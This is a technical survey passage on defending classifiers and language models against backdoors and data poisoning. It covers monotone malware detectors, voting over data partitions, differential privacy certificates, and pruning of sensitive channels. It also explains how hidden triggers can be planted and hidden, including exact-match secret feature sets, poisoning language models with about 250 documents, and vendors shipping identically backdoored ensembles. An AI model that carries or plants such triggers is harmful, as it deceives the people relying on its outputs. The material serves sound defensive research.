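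| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, under attack | Detected malware that the attack hid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 48.1 | 36.7 | 96.5% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, all weights non-negative | 13.1 | 13.1 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |

The monotone head lowers MalSets' F1 by a fifth when there is no attack. Under attack, the version without the head scores almost as well, because the monthly updates train it to recognise altered malware. That version's F1 falls further, to 30.3, if the attacker keeps adding code until the app is unlikely to be among the 400 that analysts label. An F1 of 38.4 means that MalSets misses much of the malware or raises many false alarms, and the guarantee does not help with the malware it misses.

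Monotonicity makes some errors unavoidable. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, a monotone detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the benign one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 selected features, but 3% when it uses the full feature set, as MalSets does.

### From evasion to planted triggers

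All these studies test evasion, in which an attacker alters a program to fool an honestly trained detector, and none tests a planted trigger. Incer and colleagues assume clean training data, and Herzog and colleagues state that monotonicity does not prevent data poisoning. The claim that a monotone detector rules out planted triggers that only add to a program is deduced from the guarantee. The deduction is safe because the inequality f(S ∪ T) ≥ f(S), like a Lipschitz certificate, depends only on the finished model.

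A poisoner may still be able to make the detector overlook a whole family of malware without a trigger. Herzog and colleagues also suggest that someone could poison MalSets by adding malicious features to benign training apps.

A defender who wants to keep an ordinary detector can run a monotone one alongside it and flag any program that either one flags. Incer and colleagues combined a monotone classifier that detected 56% of malware with an ordinary one that detected 69%. Together they detected 73%, with false alarms on about 1% of benign programs. If the ordinary detector contains a hidden trigger that consists of additions to a program, the trigger can make only that detector miss the malware, and the monotone one will still detect 56% of malware.

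Microsoft has used monotone models in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018, alongside its ordinary classifiers. It reports that they detect less malware overall, but that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches.

### Triggers that remove features or raise the score

Monotonicity gives no protection against removals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured this on PDF files in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*. The contents of a PDF form a tree of objects. They trained monotone decision trees on about 13,000 files and compared them with an ordinary neural network. The table gives the share of malicious test files for which they proved that no change of the stated kind would hide the malware.

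| Change to the file | Monotone trees | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of insertions | 99% | 0% |
| Deletions within one main branch | 6–9% | 90% |
| Deletions within two main branches | 0% | 50% |

The monotone trees were about 99% accurate, but they raised false alarms on 1.8% to 1.9% of benign files, compared with 0.07% for the ordinary network. The deletion figures overstate the danger, because some deletions also destroy the malicious code. Still, Chen and colleagues built an attack that moved the malicious code to another part of the file and deleted other objects. It evaded a monotone model on every file tested, with at most ten feature changes per file.

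Adding something to a program can also remove a feature. Incer and colleagues treat "not signed by this trusted company" as a suspicious feature, so adding the company's signature removes that feature and can lower the score. They consider this infeasible for an attacker, and they include only well-known companies that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in their data. The restriction matters because, according to Microsoft, malware authors have obtained valid signing certificates by impersonating real businesses. Microsoft's own monotone models ignore certificates.

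Triggers that raise the score also remain possible. A dishonest trainer could make the detector flag any program that contains a secret string, and someone who got the string into a competitor's product could then get that product blocked. Incer and colleagues expect attackers to have less reason to do this than to hide malware.

### A secret pattern among 10²⁹

A secret rule is easy to find in a monotone detector with only one input. As the input rises, the detector's yes-or-no answer can change only from "no" to "yes", so it changes at most once, and a tester can locate that change among a million values with about 20 queries. A monotone detector with many inputs can contain far more secret rules.

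Take n features, where n is even and each feature is either present or absent. Let the detector pass every program with fewer than n/2 features and flag every program with more. For programs with exactly n/2 features, choose the answers in any way at all. Every such detector is monotone:

- If a program has fewer than n/2 features, the detector passes it, so an addition cannot make the answer less suspicious.
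- If a program has n/2 features or more, any addition takes it above n/2, where the detector flags everything.
- Two different programs with exactly n/2 features cannot constrain each other, because turning one into the other requires at least one removal.

With n = 4, there are six possible sets of two features, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such detectors. With n = 100, the number of sets with exactly 50 features is

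100! / (50! · 50!) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁹.

The detector could flag all of these except one secret set. A tester who can only ask for verdicts learns nothing about the other sets from the verdict on one, so they have to search without guidance. At a billion queries a second, trying every set would take about three trillion years.

Complexity theorists call these slice functions. They also show why predicting a model's answers on average is much easier than finding its hidden behaviour. About 8% of all possible inputs have exactly 50 of the 100 features, and for the other 92%, the number of features alone determines the answer.

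Checking that all weights are non-negative doesn't rule out the secret set either, because even a single thresholded sum with non-negative weights can represent this detector. Someone who sees the weights of such a small model could probably spot the irregularity, but that is separate from checking monotonicity.

This trigger is consistent with the guarantee, because an attacker cannot reach it from a flagged program by only adding features. He has to remove a feature or swap one for another. It is also an exact-match trigger. Adding any feature to the secret set brings the total to 51, and the detector flags the program again.

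### Limiting speed as well as direction

*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* combines monotonicity with a Lipschitz bound, which also limits how much a removal can achieve. The construction starts with a network g that has Lipschitz constant λ in the l1 norm, so its slope in each input lies between −λ and λ. It then adds λ times the sum of the inputs that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the designated inputs).

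The extra term raises the slope in each designated input by λ, so that slope now lies between 0 and 2λ. The score therefore never falls when one of these inputs rises. The slopes in the other inputs stay between −λ and λ.

The construction needs the l1 norm because a bound in that norm limits each slope separately. To make f almost flat in two designated inputs, g must have a slope close to −λ in both. An l2 bound of λ rules this out because the two slopes together would have length of about √2·λ. Like other Lipschitz networks, this one uses GroupSort instead of ReLU. According to an earlier paper, *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), GroupSort also allows the network to be small.

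In the loan example, monotonicity alone allowed a model to refuse £10,000.00 and approve £9,999.63. Suppose the score can only fall as the requested amount rises, so the extra term has a minus sign, and suppose λ is 0.1 per £1,000. Asking for 37 pence less can then raise the score by at most twice λ times the change, or 0.2 × 0.00037 = 0.000074. Together, the two limits exclude the secret rule in both directions, except for customers whose scores are almost exactly at the threshold.

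For a malware detector, the combination gives a certificate that depends only on removals. An attacker who removes k features lowers the score by at most 2λ·k, and adding features cannot lower it. With λ = 0.01, a program that exceeds the threshold by 0.1 stays flagged unless he removes at least five features. Swapping one feature for another counts as one removal, so a secret set like the one above would have to be at least five swaps away from this program.

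The drawback is that no single feature can raise the score by more than 0.02, so one damning feature is not enough for the detector to flag a program with much confidence.

The LHCb experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used such a network to decide which particle collisions to record. The particles it looks for tend to travel further and carry more sideways momentum than the background, so the network's score is not allowed to fall as these quantities increase. The system therefore does not discard a collision for being more extreme than anything in the training data. The Lipschitz bound protects the decision from small faults in the detector.

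### Where a natural order exists

Monotonicity is useful against triggers if the inputs have an order that the score ought to follow and the changes that are easy for an attacker all make the input look worse. Malware detection can meet both conditions if the designer chooses the features carefully. Spam filtering is similar, since spammers have long added innocent words to their messages to lower the score.

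Credit scoring meets the first condition for fields such as income and existing debt. It meets the second only in part, because a customer can ask for a little less as easily as a little more. The bank therefore needs the Lipschitz bound as well. It must also leave out unordered fields, such as names and addresses, or limit them in another way.

Monotonicity also suits some medical scores, such as a lung-cancer risk score, which should not fall when a patient reports smoking more. Risk is not monotonic in body temperature, because both high and low values are dangerous, but a designer can replace temperature with two features, the number of degrees above normal and the number below.

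Images have no such order, because making a pixel brighter does not make a picture more or less like a cat. A rule that the "cat" score may never fall as pixels brighten would therefore exclude useful classifiers along with the triggers. In ordinary text, adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so an accurate model's score must be able to fall when words are added. CrowdStrike's tests added the phrase about Tibet to a prompt, but a model that writes code has no single score that added words should never lower.

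## Certifying the training run against poisoned data

Lipschitz bounds, run-time noise and monotonicity all constrain a finished model. A defender who trains the model can also limit how much the training data influences its answers. Suppose the bank trains its own loan classifier on 50,000 past applications bought from brokers, and suspects that one broker included doctored records.

The guarantee now concerns the whole pipeline, a function J that takes a training set D and an input x and returns a prediction J(D, x). Training is a step inside this function. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, define robustness to a joint attack on both arguments. At a given D and x, the pipeline is robust to the budgets R and r if

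J(D′, x′) = J(D, x)

for every training set D′ that differs from D in at most R examples and every input x′ within distance r of x. R limits the poisoning, and r limits the size of the trigger.

As with run-time certificates, the bank can apply the guarantee to the data and input it received. If the attacker stayed within both budgets, a model trained on the clean data would give the same answer for the clean input.

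Many older defences certify only one of the two budgets. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) report in *PECAN* that they broke defences of both types with a standard patch backdoor, which combines poisoned data with a run-time trigger.

### One vote per partition

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, ensure that each training example can influence only one of many models:

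1. Divide the training examples into N partitions by a fixed rule, such as a hash, which is a number computed from an example's content. Adding or removing one example then leaves all the others where they were.
2. Train one model on each partition, with fixed random numbers, so that the same partition always produces the same model.
3. Let the N models vote on each input, and return the class with the most votes.

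An added or removed example changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the top class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by 2. The answer is therefore safe as long as

2R < votes for the top class − votes for the runner-up.

Suppose the bank uses 100 partitions, and 68 models vote to refuse a customer while 32 vote to approve. The gap is 36, so the refusal survives 17 added or removed records, which could at worst make the vote 51 to 49. With 18, there could be a tie. The proof holds whatever the attacker puts in these records, including false labels.

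Replacing a record can do more damage than adding one. Rose and Oprea point out that, if the rule assigns records to partitions by hashing their content, the old record leaves one partition and the new one may enter another, so one replacement can change two votes. The same refusal is then safe against only eight replacements.

The argument also fails if any step outside the partitions uses all the data. If the bank rescales incomes by the average over all 50,000 records, one extreme income changes the input to every model. Choosing the training settings that work best on the full dataset causes the same problem. The bank can, however, choose a rule for assigning records to partitions that suits the attack it suspects. If it puts each broker's records in a single partition, a dishonest broker can change only one vote, however many records he doctored.

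The main drawback is that each model learns from very little data, here 500 records. In 2021, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the reason they differ still applies. A network can learn to read digits from a few dozen examples of each, but needs many more photographs to tell a cat from a dog.

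Partitioning alone gives a guarantee for a fixed input. If the bank receives a profile containing a trigger and the vote is 68 to 32, 17 or fewer inserted records cannot have caused the refusal. But the bank cannot use certified accuracy on clean test profiles to predict how the vote will go when a trigger is present.

*PECAN* adds a run-time certificate for each model's vote. Suppose 85 of the 100 models vote to refuse, and 75 of these votes have a certified radius of at least 0.25. A trigger of that size could flip the ten uncertified votes, and ten inserted records could flip ten of the certified ones. The vote would still be 65 to 35 in favour of refusal. The bank could obtain the certificates by training all 100 models as Lipschitz networks.

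### Random bags and noisy training sets

Bagging draws a random sample of k training examples, called a bag, for each model. If an attacker altered m of the n training examples, a bag drawn with replacement misses all of them with probability (1 − m/n)^k. In the worst case, every bag that contains an altered example switches its vote from the top class to the runner-up. The answer is therefore safe if

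p_A − p_B > 2 · (1 − (1 − m/n)^k),

where p_A and p_B are the shares of the vote for the top two classes. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved this kind of guarantee in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, and Rose and Oprea recover it as a special case of their own.

With bags of 100 images from MNIST's 60,000 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula covers 305 altered images. With bags of 1,000 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 and the same vote, it covers only 25, and would cover only 34 even if every model agreed. Larger bags produce better models but are more likely to contain an altered example.

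Another approach keeps all the training examples but adds random noise to them. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes an ensemble in which each model trains on a copy of the data with randomly flipped labels. The models then vote on the prediction, and the larger the winning margin, the more labels an attacker can flip without changing the result.

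Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply the same idea to backdoors by adding Gaussian noise to the training data and the test input. The formula of Cohen and colleagues for run-time noise then applies to the whole training set and the test input joined into one very long list of numbers. If an attacker moves m training examples by at most e each and adds a trigger of size t, the total l2 change is at most

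√(m·e² + t²).

With noise of scale 1 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the radius is 2.33, which covers four altered examples if e and t are both 1. Covering 400 would require a radius of 20, and the noise needed for that would make the images unrecognisable.

BagFlip, a defence from 2022, combines bagging with random changes to features and labels. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how many entries of an example an attacker can change, but not on the size of each change. According to Rose and Oprea, adding this noise cannot give a stronger certificate than bagging alone when the attacker's changes are instead limited in l2 or l-infinity norm.

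### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

A randomised procedure is differentially private if any one person's record barely changes the distribution of its results. This property was developed to protect people whose records are in a dataset, because nobody can learn much about a person from results that their record barely affects. It also limits the harm that one poisoned record can do.

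Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible results,

P(M(D) is in B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in B) + δ.

If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one altered record can multiply the share of models that approve a customer by at most e^0.1, about 1.105, and R altered records can multiply it by at most e^(0.1·R). If 90% of the models this procedure could produce would refuse the customer, 16 altered records can raise the share that approve from 10% to at most 49.5%, so the majority still refuses. With ε = 1, the same calculation guarantees a majority refusal against only one altered record.

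The usual private training method is DP-SGD, which changes ordinary gradient training in two ways. At each step, it draws a random batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the weights. It shortens any change that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of each example, and adds Gaussian noise to the total before updating the weights.

The guarantee concerns the distribution of models, so a defender needs the vote shares over many such training runs. A single privately trained model can't provide a majority vote, and it may be one of the 10% that would approve.

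In practice, a private method may also protect by dividing the data among several models. In 2024, Razmi, Lou and Xiong tested DP-SGD and other private methods against backdoors. One of them, PATE, trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. It was effective, which Razmi and colleagues attribute to this division of the data.

### Combining partitions with run-time noise

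A single pair of ε and δ describes a procedure only roughly. Saxena and colleagues instead use the procedure's privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The profiles of different random steps can be combined numerically, so a defender can analyse the training and the run-time noise separately and then calculate one certificate for both.

For partitions plus Gaussian noise, the result is a short formula. Saxena and colleagues treat the vote as a lottery that picks one of the N models at random and runs it on a noisy copy of the input. Let p be the probability that the top class wins this lottery, s the noise scale and r the l2 size of the trigger. If an attacker changes at most R partitions, the top class still wins with probability at least

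(1 − R/N) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((p − R/N) / (1 − R/N)) − r/s),

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer is safe if this exceeds one half.

Take 100 partitions, R = 10, p = 0.9, s = 0.5 and a trigger of size 0.25:

1. The attacker controls 10 of the 100 models. In the worst case, these models always voted for the top class before, so they account for 0.1 of its 0.9.
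2. The remaining 0.8 comes from the other 90 models. Among them, the top class has a share of 0.8/0.9 = 0.889, which is 1.22 standard deviations above an even split.
3. The trigger moves the input by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 standard deviations, which leaves 0.72. This corresponds to a share of 0.764.
4. Those 90 models make up 0.9 of the lottery, so the top class wins with probability at least 0.9 × 0.764 = 0.69.

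The certificate therefore covers this trigger. For a trigger of size 0.6, step 3 leaves only 0.02 standard deviations and the final bound is 0.46, so the certificate fails. The attack may still fail, because the bound assumes the worst possible models.

Each additional partition the attacker changes reduces the size of the trigger the certificate can cover. The table keeps p at 0.9 and s at 0.5.

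| Changed partitions out of 100 | Largest certified trigger (l2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0 |

With hashed partitions, replacing ten examples can change 20 partitions, so the trigger of size 0.25 is still covered. Even the top row barely covers the smallest image trigger measured earlier, which changes four entries by 0.3 each and has an l2 size of 0.60. More noise would extend the range, but only if the models still agreed on noisier inputs.

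### What the May 2026 experiments tested

Saxena and colleagues tested both partitioning and DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10. All their networks started from a version of the common image network ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet.

In the joint test on CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues compared 100 partitions with ten passes of DP-SGD through the data, while the attacker could add or remove training images and alter the test image. On MNIST, they compared 100 and 130 partitions with eight passes. In a separate MNIST test, the attacker could slightly alter a number of training images and move the test image by 0.2 in l2, a third the size of the four-entry trigger. They plot the certified accuracies but do not tabulate them, and conclude that their analysis certifies more than earlier analyses of DP-SGD.

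Their settings allow a rough estimate of the budgets. They observe that a DP-SGD step is much like adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ/γ, where σ is the noise scale and γ is the share of the data in each batch. On CIFAR-10, σ is 3 and each batch contains about 128 of 50,000 images, so σ/γ is 1,172 times the largest effect one image can have on a step. One image's effect grows with the square root of the number of steps, so over the 3,125 steps in eight passes it reaches √3,125/1,172 = 0.048 standard deviations.

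A 90% majority is 1.28 standard deviations above an even split, so it can withstand about 26 added or removed images. If the defender also adds run-time noise of scale 0.5 to resist a trigger of size 0.25, the number falls to about 24. Longer training lowers the number further, because each extra pass gives a poisoned image more chances to affect the weights.

Saxena and colleagues also correct an error in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD. The earlier analysis assumed that r altered examples could change each training update no more than one could, when they can change it up to r times as much. The certified numbers of altered examples that relied on this assumption were therefore not justified. Such an error is hard to notice in tests because attacks rarely come close to the worst case.

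Certifying DP-SGD also takes a lot of compute, because the defender has to train many models to estimate the vote shares. Partitioning needs only the N models, which the defender can reuse for every input.

### Bags, noise and triggers in one calculation

Rose and Oprea later published a more general framework. It draws random bags of examples and adds noise to their features and labels, and to the test input. Rose and Oprea then calculate how far an attack can shift the distribution of these randomised inputs.

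They measure the shift with f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, had already used them to certify predictions under run-time noise. The most useful ones here are the hockey-stick divergences. For distributions P and Q and a number β of at least 1, the divergence is the largest value that

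P(A) − β · Q(A)

can take for any event A. If β = e^ε, this is the δ in the definition of differential privacy. The two 2026 frameworks therefore rely on the same quantity, and Rose and Oprea derive the formula for partitions plus run-time noise in their own terms.

There are too many possible bags to consider one by one, so the calculation groups them by how many altered examples each contains. Suppose an attacker alters 2% of the training examples by an l2 distance of 1 each and uses a trigger of size 1. A bag of 100 contains two altered examples on average, which gives a total change of √(2 + 1) = 1.73. If the training set has 13,000 examples and every model trains on all of them, as in RAB, the total change is √(260 + 1) = 16.2. With noise of scale 1, certifying a change of 1.73 requires a majority of about 96%, whereas no realistic number of votes could certify a change of 16.2. The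 full calculation averages over bags with more or fewer altered examples.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. The table shows some of their results. "Digits 1 and 7" is a subset of MNIST that contains only those two classes and has 13,007 training images.

| Defence and data | Altered training examples | Trigger size (l2) | Certified accuracy |
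|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Oprea, digits 1 and 7 | 2%, or 260 | up to 1 | over 45% |
| RAB, digits 1 and 7 | more than 0.5%, or 65 | up to 1 | 0% |
| Bagging, CIFAR-10 | 0.05%, or 25 | no trigger | 14.7% |

In the backdoor tests, the attacker could also move each altered training image by at most 1, but could not change its label. In the bagging test on CIFAR-10, the attacker could also change labels. Certified accuracy of 45% is unimpressive for telling two digits apart, since guessing would be right about half the time, but guessing provides no guarantee.

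Adding noise to the bags helps only against small changes. On MNIST, once the attacker can move each training image by a distance of 2, the certificate is almost the same as for bagging alone. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks, where Rose and Oprea could certify some predictions on the digits 1 and 7 with up to 3.5% of the training set altered.

The limits on trigger size are also tight. A white 3×3 patch on a black MNIST background has an l2 size of 3, three times the limit in these tests. On CIFAR-10, Rose and Oprea set the limit at 0.5, smaller than any trigger measured earlier.

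### Following the training steps

Sosnin, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify an ordinary training run, whereas voting and private training require the defender to change how the model learns. They calculate a region that contains every set of weights the run could have produced from data poisoned within the attacker's budget. If every set of weights in the region gives the same answer to an input, poisoning cannot have changed that answer. To certify against a backdoor, the calculation must also allow for every permitted trigger in the input.

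The simplest version of such a calculation keeps an interval for each weight. Suppose a model has one weight, each batch has 100 examples, and each example's gradient (how strongly, and in which direction, it pushes the weight) lies between −1 and 1. One poisoned example can change the average gradient by at most 0.02. If the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient, is 0.1, the poisoned example can shift the weight by at most 0.002 in the first step.

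Later steps are harder to bound because the shifted weight also changes the gradient from the clean examples. Suppose this gradient rises by 2 for each unit that the weight rises. Training then pulls back a weight that is too high, and the true shift never exceeds 0.01. But a calculation that tracks the weight and the gradient as separate intervals misses this correction, so its interval for the weight grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, reaching 0.05 after ten steps and 91 after fifty. Better approximations track some of the dependence between these quantities, but controlling this growth over long training runs remains the central difficulty.

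Sosnin and colleagues note that most other defences against poisoning work only against known attacks, so attackers and defenders must keep responding to each other. A certificate for the training steps avoids this because it covers any attack within the budget. Exact calculations are possible for some types of model. According to Rose and Oprea, work from 2025 and 2026 certifies graph neural networks, which process networks of linked items, by approximating their training with a simpler mathematical model.

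### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The certificates cover fewer poisoned examples than known attacks use. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed about 50 poisoned examples to plant a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) planted a patch trigger with 300 of 3 million training images, or 0.01%. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against nine insertions, and bagging certified 14.7% against 25 alterations.

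In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, a team including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published a similar finding for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, although the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The attack was not reliable with 100 documents. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, so subtler behaviours may require a different number.

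Partitioning could tolerate 250 inserted documents only if the winning answer led by more than 500 votes, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the study's largest model among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million, less than a tenth of the study's smallest training set. Voting is also difficult when the output is a page of text rather than a yes-or-no decision.

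Because the number of poisoned documents stays near 250, their share of the data shrinks as the training set grows, which helps the defender. If the training set has 100 million documents and each bag contains 100,000, then 78% of the bags contain no poisoned document, and any answer on which the top class leads by more than 44 percentage points is certified. But each model would learn from only a thousandth of the text, and the defender would have to train a great many models.

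Voting may also protect better than its certificate guarantees. The proof assumes that a single poisoned document is enough to change a model's vote. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random over 100 partitions, each model is trained on two or three of them on average. If learning the trigger takes close to 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the training set, very few of the 100 models would learn it. Souly and colleagues did not test such small training sets, so this protection is not guaranteed, but partitioning is worth trying and measuring.

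A defender who underestimates R can end up certifying the attacker's answer. Suppose an attacker poisons enough records to plant the trigger in 90 of the bank's 100 models. When he uses it, the models vote 90 to 10 to approve, and the bank calculates that the approval is safe against 39 added or removed records. The calculation is correct, but the attacker poisoned more than 39 records. The defender therefore has to base R on evidence about who could have altered the data, such as how many records each broker supplied.

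### The defender has to run the training

All these certificates assume that the defender carried out the procedure as described. A dishonest vendor can deliver 100 models and claim to have trained each on a separate partition, when all of them contain the same secret rule. The models will vote unanimously on a triggered profile, so the bank's formula will return the largest possible budget, and the bank cannot detect the deception from the vote counts.

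Clean data can have the same effect. A shortcut such as recognising cows by the grass around them comes from a pattern in nearly every partition and bag, so nearly every model will learn it. Each photograph has little influence on its own, as the guarantee requires, but together the photographs teach the models the shortcut.

A defender can also rely on someone else's training without noticing. Saxena and colleagues started their ResNet18 networks from weights trained on ImageNet. Their certificates cover changes to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but not to the ImageNet images or the downloaded weights. A trigger in those weights could survive in all 100 models, because every model starts from them.

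The run-time part of a joint certificate does not have this weakness, because it depends only on the models the bank received and the noise the bank itself adds.

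## Using sensitivity measurements to find and remove triggers

A buyer often receives a network that someone else trained without any constraint. The buyer cannot certify the training run, and the network's Lipschitz bound is usually too high to give a useful certified radius. As a weaker defence, the buyer can measure which parts of the network are unusually sensitive to the input and remove them. The reasoning is that a small trigger can change the answer only if some part of the network responds strongly to it.

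### Pruning the most sensitive channels

Each layer of an image network produces a set of channels, which are maps of where the layer has found a particular pattern, such as an edge. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for channels that react to a trigger. They planted a patch backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, ran the same images through it with and without the patch, and averaged the change in each channel. In some layers, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of these also had unusually high Lipschitz bounds. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the change, but can calculate a sensitivity score from the weights:

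1. Merge each convolution with the rescaling step that follows it, so that one set of weights describes both.
2. Arrange the weights of each channel k as a matrix W_k, with a row for each input channel and a column for each position in the convolution's grid. The channel's score is the spectral norm of W_k.
3. In each layer, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the scores.
4. Prune every channel whose score exceeds μ + u·s, by setting its weights to zero. The defender chooses u.

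Multiplying this score by the spectral norms of all earlier layers would give a bound on the channel's sensitivity to the image itself. That product is the same for every channel in a layer, so it does not affect comparisons within the layer.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 score 1 and one scores 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so with u = 3 the threshold is 1.78 and the method prunes the outlier. If seven channels score 3 instead of one, the threshold rises to 3.09 and the method prunes none of them. The method can never prune more than 1/(1 + u²) of a layer's channels, which is a tenth for u = 3. It therefore depends on the backdoor using only a few channels.

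The table shows percentages averaged over seven attacks on each dataset. Trigger success is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes. Fine-tuning means further training on clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that greatly affect the output when disturbed.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 trigger success | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Tiny ImageNet trigger success |
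|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 98.7 | 63.4 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 92.5 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.5 | 18.2 | 60.9 | 17.6 |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | 93.4 | 2.8 | 62.4 | 1.9 |

Channel-Lipschitz pruning took under three seconds on an ordinary processor and used no images, while the other two methods used 500 or 1,000 clean ones. But the right u varies. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet, and found that about 9 worked best for one older type of network. A buyer without the trigger cannot measure how its success rate falls as u decreases. The buyer could lower u until accuracy on clean images starts to drop, but would then need some clean images.

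### Why a channel's score is not a bound

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that Zheng and colleagues do not thoroughly discuss how a channel's constant relates to the constant of the whole network, on which the theory relies. The relation is loose, as a simple change to a ReLU network shows. Multiplying a channel's weights and bias by 10, and dividing the next layer's weights for that channel by 10, makes the channel's score ten times as high without changing the network's answers. A channel with a high score can therefore be harmless, and a low score is weak evidence that a channel is safe, especially if the trainer is dishonest.

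The score also only approximates the channel's own sensitivity. For example, if a channel has one input and a 3×3 grid of weights all equal to 1, its matrix has spectral norm 3, but on an image of uniform brightness the convolution adds nine equal values and so multiplies them by 9. A channel with a single weight of 4 scores higher, although its true Lipschitz constant is only 4. Zheng and colleagues chose this approximation because the exact calculation is slow, and they report acceptable results with it.

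Xu and colleagues add, citing other work, that Lipschitz constants are difficult to estimate from data and that the estimates are usually too high. This does not apply to channel scores, which are computed from the weights alone. Whether an estimate from data is too high or too low also depends on the method. The steepest change found among sampled inputs can never exceed the true constant, but it may be far too low if no sample contains the trigger.

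A backdoored network may have no outlying channels. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) finds them in networks with older kinds of backdoor, but not in those with the newer kind it introduces.

### Later methods and comparisons

Xu and colleagues instead measure sensitivity to changes in the weights. On CIFAR-10, their method alters each neuron's weights by up to 30%, choosing the changes that most increase errors on clean images. Many of a backdoored model's errors then fall into the attacker's class, while a clean model's errors spread over all classes. With an added step that separates suspicious features from ordinary ones, the method flagged 290 of 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and none of 60 clean ones.

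To repair a model, Xu and colleagues train it to answer correctly despite the altered weights. This reduced average trigger success from 99.3% to 2.2%, and accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. It worked less well on an image transformer, where an overlay trigger still succeeded 26% of the time. They warn that no theory guarantees the method will remove a trigger.

The same repair method can do well in one paper and fail in another. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial neuron pruning reduced the success rate of an overlay trigger to 5%, but Xu and colleagues, using the same type of network on CIFAR-10, found that the rate remained at 97%. Zheng and colleagues tuned the method for each attack, whereas Xu and colleagues used its default settings, which is closer to what a buyer who does not know the attack could do.

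*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) are among the papers that develop more repairs of this kind. Results on text are weaker. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compares ways of choosing what to remove from transformers that classify film reviews. After pruning guided by gradients, a trigger based on sentence structure still flipped 31.7% of labels, and one based on writing style flipped 30.3%. After fine-tuning alone, the sentence-structure trigger flipped 41.7%.

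*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) shows that pruning can also activate some backdoors, so a buyer should test a pruned model as if it were new. The paper applies the margin argument to changes in the weights. An answer can change only if √2 times the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights, times the size of the weight change, is at least as large as the margin. For one CIFAR-10 image, this product stayed below the margin when up to 10% of the network was pruned, although the calculation used an estimated constant.

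### Steep on the way to the trigger, flat once there

All this suggests that a backdoored model is unusually steep. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the opposite around triggered inputs. They added Gaussian noise to an input 250 times, recorded the share p_k of noisy copies that the model put in each class k, and calculated

W = −Σ p_k · log p_k.

W is 0 if all the copies get the same class, 0.33 if they split 90 to 10 between two classes, and 2.30 if they spread evenly over ten classes. Noise changed the class of images with a working trigger less often than that of clean images, so their W was lower. The more reliably a trigger worked, the lower W tended to be, with a correlation of −0.77 on CIFAR-10. A test that compared W between batches of images almost perfectly separated working triggers from patterns the model had never learned.

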